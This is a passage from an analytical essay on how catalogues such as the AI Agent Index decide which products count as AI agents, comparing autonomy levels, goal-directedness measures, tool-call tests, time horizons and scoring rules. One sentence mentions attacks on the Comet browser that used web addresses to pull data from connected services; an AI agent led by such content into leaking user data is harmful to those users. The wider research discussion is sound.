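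Staufer and colleagues judge a product by its most capable configuration, so they in effect choose its highest level of autonomy. Feng and colleagues similarly propose autonomy certificates, in which an outside body would certify the maximum level at which an agent can operate with given tools in a given environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate if the tools or environment changed. The maximum is the sensible figure for anyone worried about what a product might do, but it is much less informative about ordinary use, since a user who never leaves plan mode has something close to a chatbot.

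Staufer and colleagues point out that users of a chat product that both answers and acts may not foresee which request will have real consequences. A range of autonomy levels reflects this uncertainty, while a single number would hide it. The AI Agent Index website nevertheless counts 13 agents with "frontier levels of autonomy" and does not specify which level qualifies or in which mode a product has to reach it.

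### Four hard cases

A research tool that reads the web for half an hour and returns a report is quite independent, and Feng and colleagues place Gemini Deep Research at L3. But if the report only appears in the chat, the tool has changed nothing and lacks write access. Staufer and colleagues separate chatbots with web search from browser agents on similar grounds, because search mainly retrieves and summarizes.

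The case for exclusion is weaker if the tool saves its report to the user's cloud drive. That is literally write access, although saving a report hardly makes a read-only tool an agent. Reading can also cause harm. Staufer and colleagues cite attacks on Perplexity's Comet browser that used web addresses to extract data from connected services, which suggests that a tool able only to open pages could still leak information. Lassiter and Bent define environmental interaction to include perceiving and understanding as well as manipulating, so a read-only tool could score above zero on a graded scale. A pass-or-fail catalogue of consequential systems should exclude it and explain that it can't change anything other people depend on.

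By contrast, an agent that asks before every command has plenty of power to change things but little independence. It is hard to place on the five levels because Feng and colleagues list approval before actions among the controls for L1 and approval of consequential actions among those for L4. The two levels differ mainly in who does the planning. An agent that works out a twenty-step job by itself but asks permission for each step plans like an L4 system under L1 control. Feng and colleagues write that an agent which must consult its user before each action has low autonomy, so a strict cataloguer could exclude it.

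That would be a mistake if the approvals are a formality. Feng and colleagues worry about "meaningless rubber stamping" by users who have stopped paying attention. They also judge that an L5 agent that can earn revenue alone poses similar risks to an L4 agent that needs one simple approval to do so. Claude Code avoids the problem because its user can turn off most of the approval requests. A catalogue could reasonably classify an agent without such a setting by who makes the plan, and record the approvals in a separate field, which the 2025 Index already has.

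A sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what a program can reach, restricts the effects of an agent's actions without requiring anyone to approve them. It can also replace some approvals. Claude Code needs fewer permission prompts when it uses its optional sandbox, which isolates its commands from other files and from the network. Feng and colleagues think the risks of L5 agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but they accept that careful development may be justified where the agent's actions cannot affect the outside world.

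Whether a sandboxed agent acts directly on the world depends on what the sandbox blocks. The terminal in ChatGPT Agent's virtual computer has limited network access, but the browser reaches real websites, so the agent's actions there have real effects. HubSpot's agents work mostly on a company's internal databases and tools, which Staufer and colleagues call "a natural sandbox". This limits the impact on outsiders, although a wrong change to a customer's record still affects the business and the customer. An agent in a fully closed sandbox has no outside effect until a person collects the result. It can still write to a computer and choose its tools, so it would pass the 2025 test in practice, but a cataloguer who cares about direct impact should exclude it.

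A chatbot can also have large effects when its user carries out its advice. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's matrix, a system that works only through people can score as high as 4, the same as an agent with intermediate power over physical objects. The 2025 test does not count this influence, because the system has no write access. Staufer and colleagues defend the distinction on the grounds that a chatbot often causes harm when someone acts on its output, for example by deploying malicious code it has written, whereas an agent can hack a website by itself.

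The distinction between acting directly and acting through the user matters less when the user isn't really deciding anything. Someone who pastes every command from a chatbot into a terminal without reading it exercises no more judgement than someone who presses "yes" at every prompt from a coding agent. The catalogue would omit the chatbot and could include the coding agent, although the same commands run on the same machine. This is defensible because a catalogue describes products and can't account for how careful each user is. Many coding agents have a setting that lets them continue without the user, whereas a chatbot without tools always needs someone to run its commands.

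## Goal-directedness and long-term planning

Few people would call a program that deletes files at random an agent. It acts directly on the world without needing approval, but its actions serve no purpose. The program lacks two of the four characteristics that Chan and colleagues identified, goal-directedness and long-term planning. Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system "acts as if" its makers had built it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective. Long-term planning mainly means making decisions that depend on one another over time.

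The words "acts as if" let an observer judge a system by its behaviour, without finding a written goal inside it or deciding whether a machine can want anything. They also cover objectives nobody intended, as when a recommender makes its users easier to predict by changing their tastes.

The term "quantifiable" is harder to apply to current products. A recommender trained to increase viewing time has a numerical objective, but a browser agent asked to plan a pleasant weekend in Lisbon doesn't. A strict reading of the definition would rank the recommender as more goal-directed than most products now sold as agents.

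### The thermostat problem

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose analysis Chan and colleagues cite, asked when it makes sense to explain a thing's behaviour by its goals. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, summarize two of his strategies for predicting behaviour. In the physical stance, an observer predicts what a thing will do from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. In the intentional stance, the observer treats it as a rational agent and predicts its actions from its beliefs and desires.

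An observer can describe almost anything in terms of goals, including a falling stone that "wants" to reach the ground. But Newton's laws explain why the stone follows a parabola, which its supposed desire does not. A goal description is harder to dismiss for a thermostat. "If the room is colder than the setting, start heating" describes a mechanism, while "keep the room close to the setting" describes a goal. The two descriptions are about equally simple, and Dennett called the thermostat the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance.

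Goal-directedness is difficult to use as an inclusion criterion. If a system qualifies whenever someone can describe it as pursuing a goal, even a stone qualifies. If the description must also be useful, a stone is excluded, but a thermostat is a borderline case and a lot of ordinary software has a stronger claim than a thermostat. For example, most people would find it more useful to hear that a spam filter "tries" to keep junk out of the inbox than to read a description of its code.

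Orseau and colleagues discuss AlphaGo's policy network, which can play Go at a high level by reacting to the board, without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short. Any large language model can likewise be described more briefly by its goals than by its mechanism, even a plain chatbot without tools, which neither edition of the AI Agent Index would include.

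Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, see little reason to deny that a robot vacuum cleaner is an agent of a limited kind if it learns a map of the room, checks the dust and switches itself on when necessary. A motion-sensitive light switch, which only has a fixed response to a stimulus, has hardly any agency in their view. They describe each system by a profile of seven capacities, so they don't need to set a minimum standard for agency, but a cataloguer needs one to decide which systems to include.

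### Three formal measures

Researchers have tried to turn the intentional stance into something they can calculate. Orseau and colleagues compare how well goals and fixed rules account for the same recorded behaviour. Let A be the probability of the system's actions if it was pursuing a goal from some list of possible goals, and let D be the probability of those actions if it was following a rule from some list of possible rules. An observer who starts out undecided should then conclude:

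P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

The test case was a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. Under the device hypothesis, the triangle chooses each move based on its last move and whatever is in front of it, while under the agent hypothesis it heads for one of the balloons, with some allowance for mistakes. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its moves were more than 900 times as probable under the agent hypothesis. When it ran in circles, or turned whenever it met a wall, the device hypothesis fit much better, although a spectator might have said that it "wanted to avoid walls". A 66-step route to a balloon 36 steps away still counted as agent-like, because a simple rule was unlikely to reach the balloon.

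Whether a system counts as an agent depends on which goals and rules the observer considers. In one run, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned towards the green one. The agent hypothesis scored higher than the device hypothesis only if it allowed the triangle to change goals along the way. Orseau and colleagues call their definition of agency "relative" because it depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases. Two cataloguers could therefore apply the formula correctly to the same product and disagree about whether it is an agent.

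In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that this method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that fits a pipe perfectly blocks the water very well, but only by accident. They propose that an agent is a system that would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. The rock fails this test because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

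In one example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time and in the left-hand square otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose 75% of the time and slips the other way otherwise. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, against 0.30 if it chooses left. An experimenter then moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. If the mouse switches to the left, the location of the cheese was part of the reason for its choice. The experimenter could also make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually goes the wrong way, in which case a mouse that wants the cheese should aim away from it.

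A thermostat fails this test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch the cooler on when the room is cold. However, its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, which would only behave differently after retraining.

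This is awkward for a catalogue of products, because it can attribute agency to the company's training process and none to the product itself. Agents built on language models may do better than the thermostat, because a user can tell them that something has changed. If a browser agent reads a notice that the "confirm" button now cancels the order, and looks for another way to buy the item, it has adapted without retraining. A tester would have to find out whether a given product does this reliably.

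MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, return to Dennett's idea that goals are worth mentioning if they help with prediction, and measure how much they help. The tester picks a possible goal and works out how systems pursuing it with various levels of competence would behave, assuming as little else about them as possible. The score compares the best of these predictions with guessing at random. For each decision, it is the average value of:

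ln(probability the best prediction gave to the action taken) − ln(1 / number of possible actions)

The total score is the sum of the scores for all the decisions. For example, suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives the cheese side a probability of 0.8, for an average logarithm of −0.50. Guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0. A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

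A thermostat that made a thousand correct decisions to switch the heating on or off could score as much as 693 on this measure, while a browser agent that booked a hotel in twenty steps, with ten options at each, could score no more than about 46. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that a system is goal-directed. The thermostat's result makes sense on that reading, because a thousand correct decisions are very strong evidence that it controls the temperature, even though it does nothing else. But a catalogue that admitted systems above a certain score would include many thermostats.

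The result also depends on which outcomes the tester measures. If the tester counts the system's own actions as an outcome, any system that always responds the same way to the same situation gets the maximum score, because one can always say its goal was to do exactly what it did. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces. The score may also be misleadingly low if the tester leaves out the outcome the system is pursuing.

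### Tests on language models

A system can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, count only the second kind of failure as a lack of goal-directedness. Their measure places a model's actual result between what random actions would achieve and what the model could achieve by making full use of its abilities:

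goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (full-ability result − random result)

Suppose that random choices would produce a tower 15 cm high, and a model that is able to build one 18 cm high builds one of 17 cm. It scores 2/3. A weaker model that could reach only 17 cm, and did, would score 1.

Everitt and colleagues estimated what each model could do by splitting larger tasks into parts and testing the parts separately. The tasks involved three to five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, the model had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but each measurement contained random error, so repeated measurements would give a better estimate of the block's height. In other tasks, the model had to divide the blocks between two towers of nearly equal height, build the towers while some actions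 went wrong and irrelevant text from Wikipedia appeared, or do everything together.

The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not fully use their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and noted that it should probably take more measurements, but did not take them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness.

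The models ranked in roughly the same order of goal-directedness on every task, which suggests that the tests measure something fairly stable about each model. This ranking differed from their ranking by performance. GPT-4o, for instance, was nearly perfect at building a configuration when it had nothing else to do, but no better than the others when it also had to work out the configuration. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they remained well below what its abilities allowed.

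All eight models are old, so their scores are weak evidence about current products. Everitt and colleagues also tested the models without the kind of scaffold that a commercial agent has, and only on goals stated in the prompt. A low score could reflect competing goals. For example, a model that its developer had trained to finish quickly might take few measurements because it was pursuing that goal too, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

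In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how easily irrelevant objects distract a model. They had OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B find its way to a goal square on a fully visible grid. It made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When it needed a key to open a door on the way, it reached the goal in every run.

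The researchers then removed the door but left the now useless key. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. In another set of grids, which had two equally short routes with a useless key on one route, the model picked up the key about two-thirds of the time. An observer who saw only those runs might conclude that the model's goal was to collect keys.

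Arghal and colleagues argue that behaviour alone can't settle what a system is pursuing, partly because a system with other goals might behave well when doing so served them. They also examined the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing the grid. From these they recovered a rough map showing the positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. This is better evidence than behaviour alone, but so far it covers only one fairly small model on one kind of puzzle.

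### Why a catalogue can't use these tests

All of these methods require more than a description of the product.

| Method | What a tester needs |
|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | A record of what the system observed and did, and a list of possible goals and rules |
| Kenton and colleagues | The ability to change the effects of the system's actions and let it find out |
| MacDermott and colleagues | The ability to run different policies in the system's environment |
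| Everitt and colleagues | Repeated runs of a whole task and of each of its parts |
| Arghal and colleagues | Repeated runs and access to the model's internal activations |

Staufer and colleagues could use only public material and, where possible, user accounts for the products. A help page can list an agent's tools, but it can't show whether the agent would stop measuring too early or pursue a useless key. Even with an account, a tester can't see a closed model's activations and can rarely change what a "buy" button does on a real website.

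The 2025 Index does not make goal-directedness a separate criterion. It keeps only the requirement that an agent can pursue high-level objectives, and combines this with planning under the name "goal complexity". This seems the right decision, because under a loose reading of goal-directedness every product with a tool loop would pass, as would a thermostat. The criterion would then exclude nothing of interest, and applying any stricter reading would have required guesswork.

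### Planning as a separate property

Combining goal-directedness with long-term planning hides the difference between them. A thermostat acts as if it has a goal but has no plan, since each action depends only on the current temperature. Chai and Railton give the living example of a sponge larva, which cannot plan but can swim towards light, dodge immediate threats and find a suitable place to settle on a reef. They list the capacity to have goals and direct resources towards them separately from the capacity to form and carry out sequences of actions over time.

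A system can also plan without having a fixed goal. A car's navigation software works out a route of a hundred turns to whatever address the driver enters, and replaces it as soon as the driver enters another. Most commercial agents are similar in that users supply the goals, often several in an afternoon, and the product is useful because it can plan for all of them.

Chan and colleagues also count predicting the distant future as long-term planning. That is too broad for a catalogue of agents, because a climate model would score highly. A more useful sign of planning is that later decisions depend on earlier ones. Someone who books a conference trip has to know the dates before choosing a flight, and the flight limits the choice of hotel. Someone who sorts 500 emails into folders makes many more decisions, but could make them in any order.

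Long-term goals can show up in short-term behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's actions can affect next week only through their effects on tomorrow, the agent must be at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's outcome as towards next week's. A tester therefore doesn't always have to wait a week to find signs of a week-long goal. Those signs don't show that the agent can carry out its plan, since it may start well and lose track on the third day.

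### The three-call test

The 2025 Index's practical test for goal complexity is much simpler than the planning it is meant to detect. To pass, an agent must be "reliably capable of at least three autonomous tool calls" and must accept a high-level task without step-by-step instructions.

A minimum of three tool calls excludes the simplest assistants. A voice assistant that turns on a lamp makes one call. A support chatbot that looks up an order and reports its status also makes one, or two if it then issues a refund. Requiring a third call at least ensures that the system continues to act after seeing some results. But the third call does not mark the start of planning, and the interface study by Feng, Kim and colleagues required only two action steps.

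A system can meet the test's minimum number of calls whether or not the calls depend on one another. An assistant asked for the weather in Paris, Rome and Madrid can make three calls without planning. An agent that finds a free evening in the user's calendar, looks for a restaurant with a table that evening and books it also makes three calls, but each of the last two depends on the one before.

The number of calls also depends on how developers package their tools. A scaffold with a tool called "book flight" might need one call where a browser agent would need forty clicks and keystrokes. A coding tool could write a program that renames ten thousand files and run it with a single command. If planning is judged by the number of calls, the browser agent appears to plan far more than the others, although the only difference is how much work each call does.

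Inefficient agents also make more calls. Gemini 1.5 Pro took five measurements in the block task before it began building, so that run would exceed the minimum number of calls, even though Everitt and colleagues used it to illustrate a lack of goal-directedness. Some of the weaker models in their study got stuck repeating the same measurement. Lassiter and Bent's survey includes two measures that would detect such behaviour. The loop rate is the share of an agent's actions that repeat earlier ones, so an agent that tries the same broken link ten times has a loop rate of 0.9. The efficiency ratio divides the fewest actions a task requires by the number the agent took. An agent that needs three calls for a one-call job scores 0.33, well below the proposed minimum of 0.80, but would pass a test that only counted calls.

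The other half of the test, accepting a high-level task, is better evidence of planning. If an agent receives only an objective and nobody laid out the steps in advance, it presumably worked them out itself. A better test would combine the two halves by requiring the agent to complete a task from a single high-level instruction, with at least two later actions that depend on the results of earlier ones. A cataloguer could often check this from a recorded demo, and the result wouldn't change if the developer merged three tools into one.

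"Reliably" is the hardest part of the test to meet. If an agent gets each call right 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will complete three in a row about 86% of the time and twenty in a row about 36% of the time. The 2025 criterion doesn't specify a success rate or the tasks, and an agent that can reliably look up three weather forecasts may not be able to book three flights.

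Testers measure reliability by running the same tasks repeatedly. Lassiter and Bent give the standard calculation, which scores each run as 1 for success or 0 for failure and takes the average and variance for each task. Both figures matter because an agent that fails every time has zero variance and is, in a sense, perfectly consistent.

A short record without failures can overstate an agent's reliability. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time has about a 6% chance of completing ten runs without a failure. To be 95% confident that the true rate is at least 95%, a tester would need 59 successes in a row. A product demo normally shows one success, chosen by the company. Staufer and colleagues could therefore test in practice only whether an agent *can* make three calls, which is a much weaker requirement than making them reliably.

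### Time horizons

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, uses a measure that is more informative about long tasks. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs AI models on the same tasks. It then fits a curve that shows how a model's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. A horizon of 12 hours means that the model completes about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person 12 hours, however long the model itself takes.

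Task-completion time horizons have grown quickly. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) puts an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the figure for Mythos Preview is best read as a lower bound. The estimates also depend on the statistical model, and a correction in March 2026 reduced the values for some recent models by up to 20%. METR published figures for a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026, but didn't consider them robust.

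Three tool calls is a very low bar compared with these horizons. Finding an order, refunding it and emailing the customer might take a person five minutes. The three-call test can't distinguish the strongest agents from barely adequate ones, though that doesn't settle whether a catalogue should raise its minimum as models improve. A time horizon can distinguish them, and it avoids several of the problems with counting calls. It counts only finished tasks, doesn't depend on how much work each call does, and comes with a stated success rate.

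That success rate is only 50%, though, which is too low for an agent that issues refunds. METR also calculates an 80% horizon, which is necessarily shorter. The time a task takes a person is also an imperfect measure of how much planning it requires. Copying figures from a thousand receipts would take a person days, but the entries don't depend on one another. A long horizon is good evidence of planning only if the test tasks require planning, as large software tasks usually do.

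The larger difficulty for a cataloguer is that METR measures models, with its own scaffold and test tasks, whereas a catalogue lists products. A terminal tool and a customer-service agent built on the same model would be assigned the same time horizon, even if the customer-service agent only read orders and issued refunds, and never received a task longer than ten minutes. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents in the 2025 Index rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models, so a column of time horizons would mostly sort the products by model supplier. To measure a product's time horizon, someone would have to run that product on timed tasks with its own tools, permission prompts and usage limits.

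## Thresholds, degrees and ways of combining criteria

Most of the properties that make a system an agent come in degrees, but a catalogue must either include or exclude each product, so its compilers have to decide how much of each property is enough. They also have to decide whether a system needs every property or can make up for weakness in one with strength in another. This choice can change the list as much as the thresholds do.

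### Agency as a matter of degree

Bent traces the idea of a spectrum to Wooldridge and Jennings, who in 1995 distinguished a "weak" notion of agency from a "stronger" one. An agent in the weak sense acts autonomously, interacts with other agents, responds to its environment and takes the initiative. The stronger notion adds human-like attributes such as belief, intention and obligation.

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, OpenAI, 2023) later named this spectrum "agenticness", the degree to which a system can "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision". Its four components are the complexity of the goals, the complexity of the environment, adaptability, and independent execution. Each is a matter of degree, and none has a threshold at which a system becomes an agent.

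Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that without the degrees, regulators may hold very different agents to identical standards, creating needless barriers for some and dangerous gaps in oversight for others. A catalogue that records only that two products are agents makes the same mistake more likely.

The case for a yes or no is practical too, since compilers need to know which products to spend days documenting.

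### Rules of combination

When cataloguers turn four properties into yes-or-no tests, a system can produce 16 patterns of results. The number of patterns that qualify depends heavily on how many tests a system must pass.

| Rule | Patterns that qualify, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| All four properties | 1 |
| At least three | 5 |
| At least two | 11 |
| At least one | 15 |

The rule in the top row is conjunctive, so a system that fails any criterion is excluded, however well it meets the others. The other three rules require a system to meet only enough of the criteria. The patterns aren't equally common among real products, since developers who give a system tools usually also want it to plan, but the gap between the rows is large enough to matter.

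Wissuchek and Zschech (2025), in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, used the loosest of these rules to collect 43 systems to test a classification scheme. A system needed only one of four features: interaction with its environment, autonomy, adaptability, or goal-directed behaviour. This suited the scheme, which was meant to describe even systems with very little agency.

A cataloguer who scores a system on each criterion can require a minimum total or look only at the lowest score. Requiring the lowest score to reach some level is the same as a conjunctive rule that requires the score on every criterion to reach that level.

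Adding ratings into a total lets strengths compensate for weaknesses, at a rate the designer may never have considered. A directory might, for example, rate AI tools from 0 to 4 on nine dimensions and add the ratings for a score out of 36. One tool could score 20 with middling ratings throughout, and another with five 4s and four 0s. If one of those 0s were for the ability to act, the second tool could do nothing outside the conversation but would still rank level with the first.

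Adding up scores also counts overlapping properties more than once. Chan and colleagues thought that autonomy overlapped with all four of their characteristics, so a total that included autonomy and those four would count the same quality repeatedly. A conjunctive rule, which requires every property, avoids this problem because requiring the same thing twice excludes no additional systems.

A conjunctive rule, which requires a system to meet every criterion, is more likely to exclude qualifying systems when cataloguers make mistakes. If they judge each of four criteria correctly 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, a system that meets all four will pass a conjunctive rule only about 66% of the time, compared with about 95% for an "at least three" rule. However, the looser rule would also admit systems that lack one property altogether, and that may be the property readers care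 about. Staufer and colleagues reduced the risk of wrongful exclusion by fully documenting ambiguous products before deciding whether to include them.

The wording of the 2025 Index suggests two different rules. It describes agents as systems that exhibit "to some significant degree, a combination" of the four properties, nearly the same wording Casper and colleagues used a year earlier. On its own, this would require a system to have enough of the properties, without specifying how many. But the next sentence of the 2025 Index requires all four, so a research tool that can only return a report doesn't qualify, however well it plans.

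Staufer and colleagues applied the stricter sentence. Anyone who borrows their definition should therefore quote the requirement and the specific tests, because the looser phrase would cover more systems than they listed.

A conjunctive rule makes sense when a system lacking any one of the required properties would be irrelevant to the catalogue's purpose. If the purpose is to track systems that can do damage or useful work by themselves, this is true of the ability to act, but much less clearly true of versatility. Each condition can exclude a system on its own, so each needs its own justification.

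### Profiles and graded scales

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give each system an "agentic profile", which rates it separately on four dimensions, with no combined score. A total would hide differences between systems. For example, the autonomy and generality ratings add up to 6 for both a Waymo car and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, although the car drives through a city without help and Claude does a wide variety of office work under closer direction.

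Their scheme still sets a threshold at the bottom of two of the scales. They write that an entity is not an agent if it has no goal or can't influence its environment. An agent must therefore meet both criteria, but the bar is very low because influence through people counts. ChatGPT-3.5 gets a profile, as the other systems do, even though it could only reply with text.

Bent sets a higher bar and then grades whatever clears it. Her proposal has three minimum requirements:

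- The system must take actions that change its environment in a meaningful, lasting and observable way.
- It must pursue goals through planning over several steps, and adapt them to its environment.
- It must keep an up-to-date representation of its environment, which should persist between interactions.

Bent rates each qualifying system as threshold, intermediate or advanced on five dimensions: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal complexity, and temporal coherence. One of Bent's examples is a system rated advanced on environmental interaction, threshold on learning and adaptation, and intermediate on the other three. Like Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profiles, these ratings are not combined into a total score.

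The third requirement could exclude Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, depending on what counts as an "interaction". According to Wissuchek and Zschech, Operator remembered the state of a page during a session but stored nothing between runs. It therefore meets the requirement if an interaction is one message, but not if it is a whole session. On the second reading Operator isn't an agent, even though it could fill in and submit forms on real websites. A minimum requirement needs careful wording, because a single phrase can exclude a system that is strong on everything else.

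Wissuchek and Zschech's own scheme scores systems from 0 to 3 on each of eight dimensions. A score of 0 means non-agentic, 1 means basic, 2 means sophisticated, and 3 means a speculative level resembling general intelligence. They do not set an overall score at which a system counts as an agent.

| Scheme | Dimensions | Scale | Line between agents and other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit and colleagues | 4 | Degrees without numbers | None |
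| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | 4 | 0 to 5 | No goal or no influence on the environment |
| Bent | 5 | Three levels | Three minimum requirements |
| Wissuchek and Zschech | 8 | 0 to 3 | None overall; 0 is non-agentic on that dimension |

### Four products under seven rules

Wissuchek and Zschech scored four products as they stood in February 2025, and their scores can be used to compare which of these systems different rules would include. OpenAI's Deep Research reads web sources and uploaded documents and writes a report, and its Operator navigates websites. Microsoft's Copilot Agents automate repeatable office tasks, and its Copilot Chat answers questions using the web.

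| Dimension | Deep Research | Copilot Agents | Copilot Chat | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge scope | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reasoning | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Self-improvement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Normative alignment | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Perception | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Interactivity | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Operation | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Contextualization | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total out of 24** | **10** | **11** | **6** | **14** |

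A system scores 0 on reasoning if it gives one-shot answers, 1 if it breaks a task into steps and 2 if it revises its plan along the way. It scores 0 on interactivity if it takes no action in its environment, 1 if it uses existing tools and 2 if it builds new ones. Operation describes whether the system runs only on request, in sessions or continuously. Contextualization is how much it remembers, and normative alignment is how far it takes account of rules and social or ethical norms.

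| Rule | Deep Research | Copilot Agents | Copilot Chat | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total of at least 10 | In | In | Out | In |
| Total of at least 11 | Out | In | Out | In |
| Total of at least 12 | Out | Out | Out | In |
| At least 2 on half the dimensions | Out | In | Out | In |
| At least 1 on every dimension | Out | Out | Out | In |
| At least 1 on reasoning | In | Out | Out | In |
| At least 1 on interactivity | Out | In | Out | In |

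Operator qualifies under every rule and Copilot Chat under none, so the choice of rule affects only Deep Research and Copilot Agents. Deep Research plans and revises its work but can't act on anything, while Copilot Agents can update records but handle each task in a single pass. Copilot Agents lead by 11 points to 10 on the total, but counting reasoning twice would put Deep Research ahead by 12 to 11.

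The scores are also less certain than they appear in the table. Wissuchek and Zschech tested the products and read the developers' documentation, but they relied on "informed estimations" where information was missing. Some scores are debatable even under the paper's own definitions. Deep Research gets 0 for interactivity because it only retrieves and synthesizes content, but it searches the web, and level 1 covers any system that can use external tools. With a 1, it would tie with Copilot Agents at 11 and pass the rule requiring at least 1 on every dimension, which it fails in the table. A one-point difference at the minimum can therefore decide whether a system passes a conjunctive rule.

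Wissuchek and Zschech add up the scores on the first four dimensions as "cognitive agency" and on the last four as "environmental agency", and count a system as high on either if it scores at least 6 out of 12. A high score on one dimension can make up for a low score on another in the same group, but not in the other group. Deep Research, which scores 7 for cognitive and 3 for environmental agency, is classed as a "research agent". Copilot Agents (5 and 6) is a "task agent", Operator (8 and 6) a "complex agent" and Copilot Chat (4 and 2) a "simple agent".

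These labels depend on the cut-off too. With a cut-off of 5 points, Copilot Agents would join Operator as a complex agent. With a cut-off of 7, Copilot Agents would become a simple agent and Operator a research agent, although that label poorly describes a product that fills in forms. Wissuchek and Zschech offer the two-group version as an illustration and don't claim that 6 is the right cut-off.

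A more serious problem is that some of the dimensions have little to do with whether a system is an agent. Normative alignment is the clearest case. Operator scores 2 on it for safeguards such as handing control back to the user and protections against malicious websites. If removing these safeguards lowered the score to 0, Operator's total would drop to 12 and it would fail the rule that requires at least 1 on every dimension. A cataloguer who applied that rule would exclude Operator for being unsafe, even though it would still browse and submit forms as before, with fewer limits.

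Wissuchek and Zschech used Deep Research itself to find systems, score them against a draft of the scheme and propose changes. The tool's most notable addition was the normative alignment dimension, which they say had also come up in an earlier trial run with it. They checked its output but acknowledge that they couldn't verify every citation it produced.

Another limitation of the scale is that adding its scores assumes the steps between levels are equal in size. The levels are ordered, but nothing shows that the step from one-shot answers to simple planning is as large as the step from a session to continuous running.

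For a catalogue of consequential agents, the most defensible rule based on these scores would require at least 1 on both reasoning and interactivity and ignore the other six dimensions. These two scores show whether the system works out its own steps and whether it can act on them. Only Operator passes among these four products, as it would if the rule required at least 1 on all eight dimensions. But the two-part rule would keep Operator on the list even if its safeguards disappeared.

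### ChatGPT-4o as a reference point

As part of their threshold, Casper and colleagues excluded systems without a "meaningfully higher degree of agency than ChatGPT-4o", judged on Chan and colleagues' four characteristics. According to a footnote, ChatGPT-4o could hold an open-ended conversation and use web searches in its answers, and users could customize its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation.

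A comparison with ChatGPT is easier to understand than an abstract criterion, because most readers in early 2025 had used ChatGPT and had a rough idea of what "more agentic than that" would mean. Few could have said what counts as significant underspecification.

Such a comparison is straightforward if one system scores at least as high as the other on every dimension. Copilot Chat is a chatbot with web access, so it can stand in for ChatGPT-4o here. Deep Research, Copilot Agents and Operator all equal or exceed it on each of the eight dimensions, so they score higher overall however the dimensions are weighted. The only remaining judgement is whether the difference is "meaningful".

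Deep Research and Copilot Agents can't be ranked this way, because each exceeds the other on some characteristic. A scripted phone assistant that can cancel bookings is also hard to rank against ChatGPT-4o, because it acts more directly but has far less freedom over how it does so. Whether it has a "higher degree of agency" depends on how much each characteristic counts, and the published rule assigns no weights. The missing weights matter most for customer-service products like this one. Casper and colleagues note that many such products sold as agentic didn't meet their criteria.

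A threshold set by comparison with a product can also shift as the product changes. If later compilers compared each candidate with the current version of ChatGPT, the threshold would rise as ChatGPT improved, unless they kept to the abilities in the footnote.

By the end of 2025 ChatGPT had gained agentic features, and Staufer and colleagues, who used fixed tests such as write access, included it because of its more autonomous modes. A test that required systems to be more agentic than the current version of ChatGPT would have excluded ChatGPT itself. It might well have excluded Claude and Gemini too, because Staufer and colleagues describe all three as working in the same turn-by-turn way.

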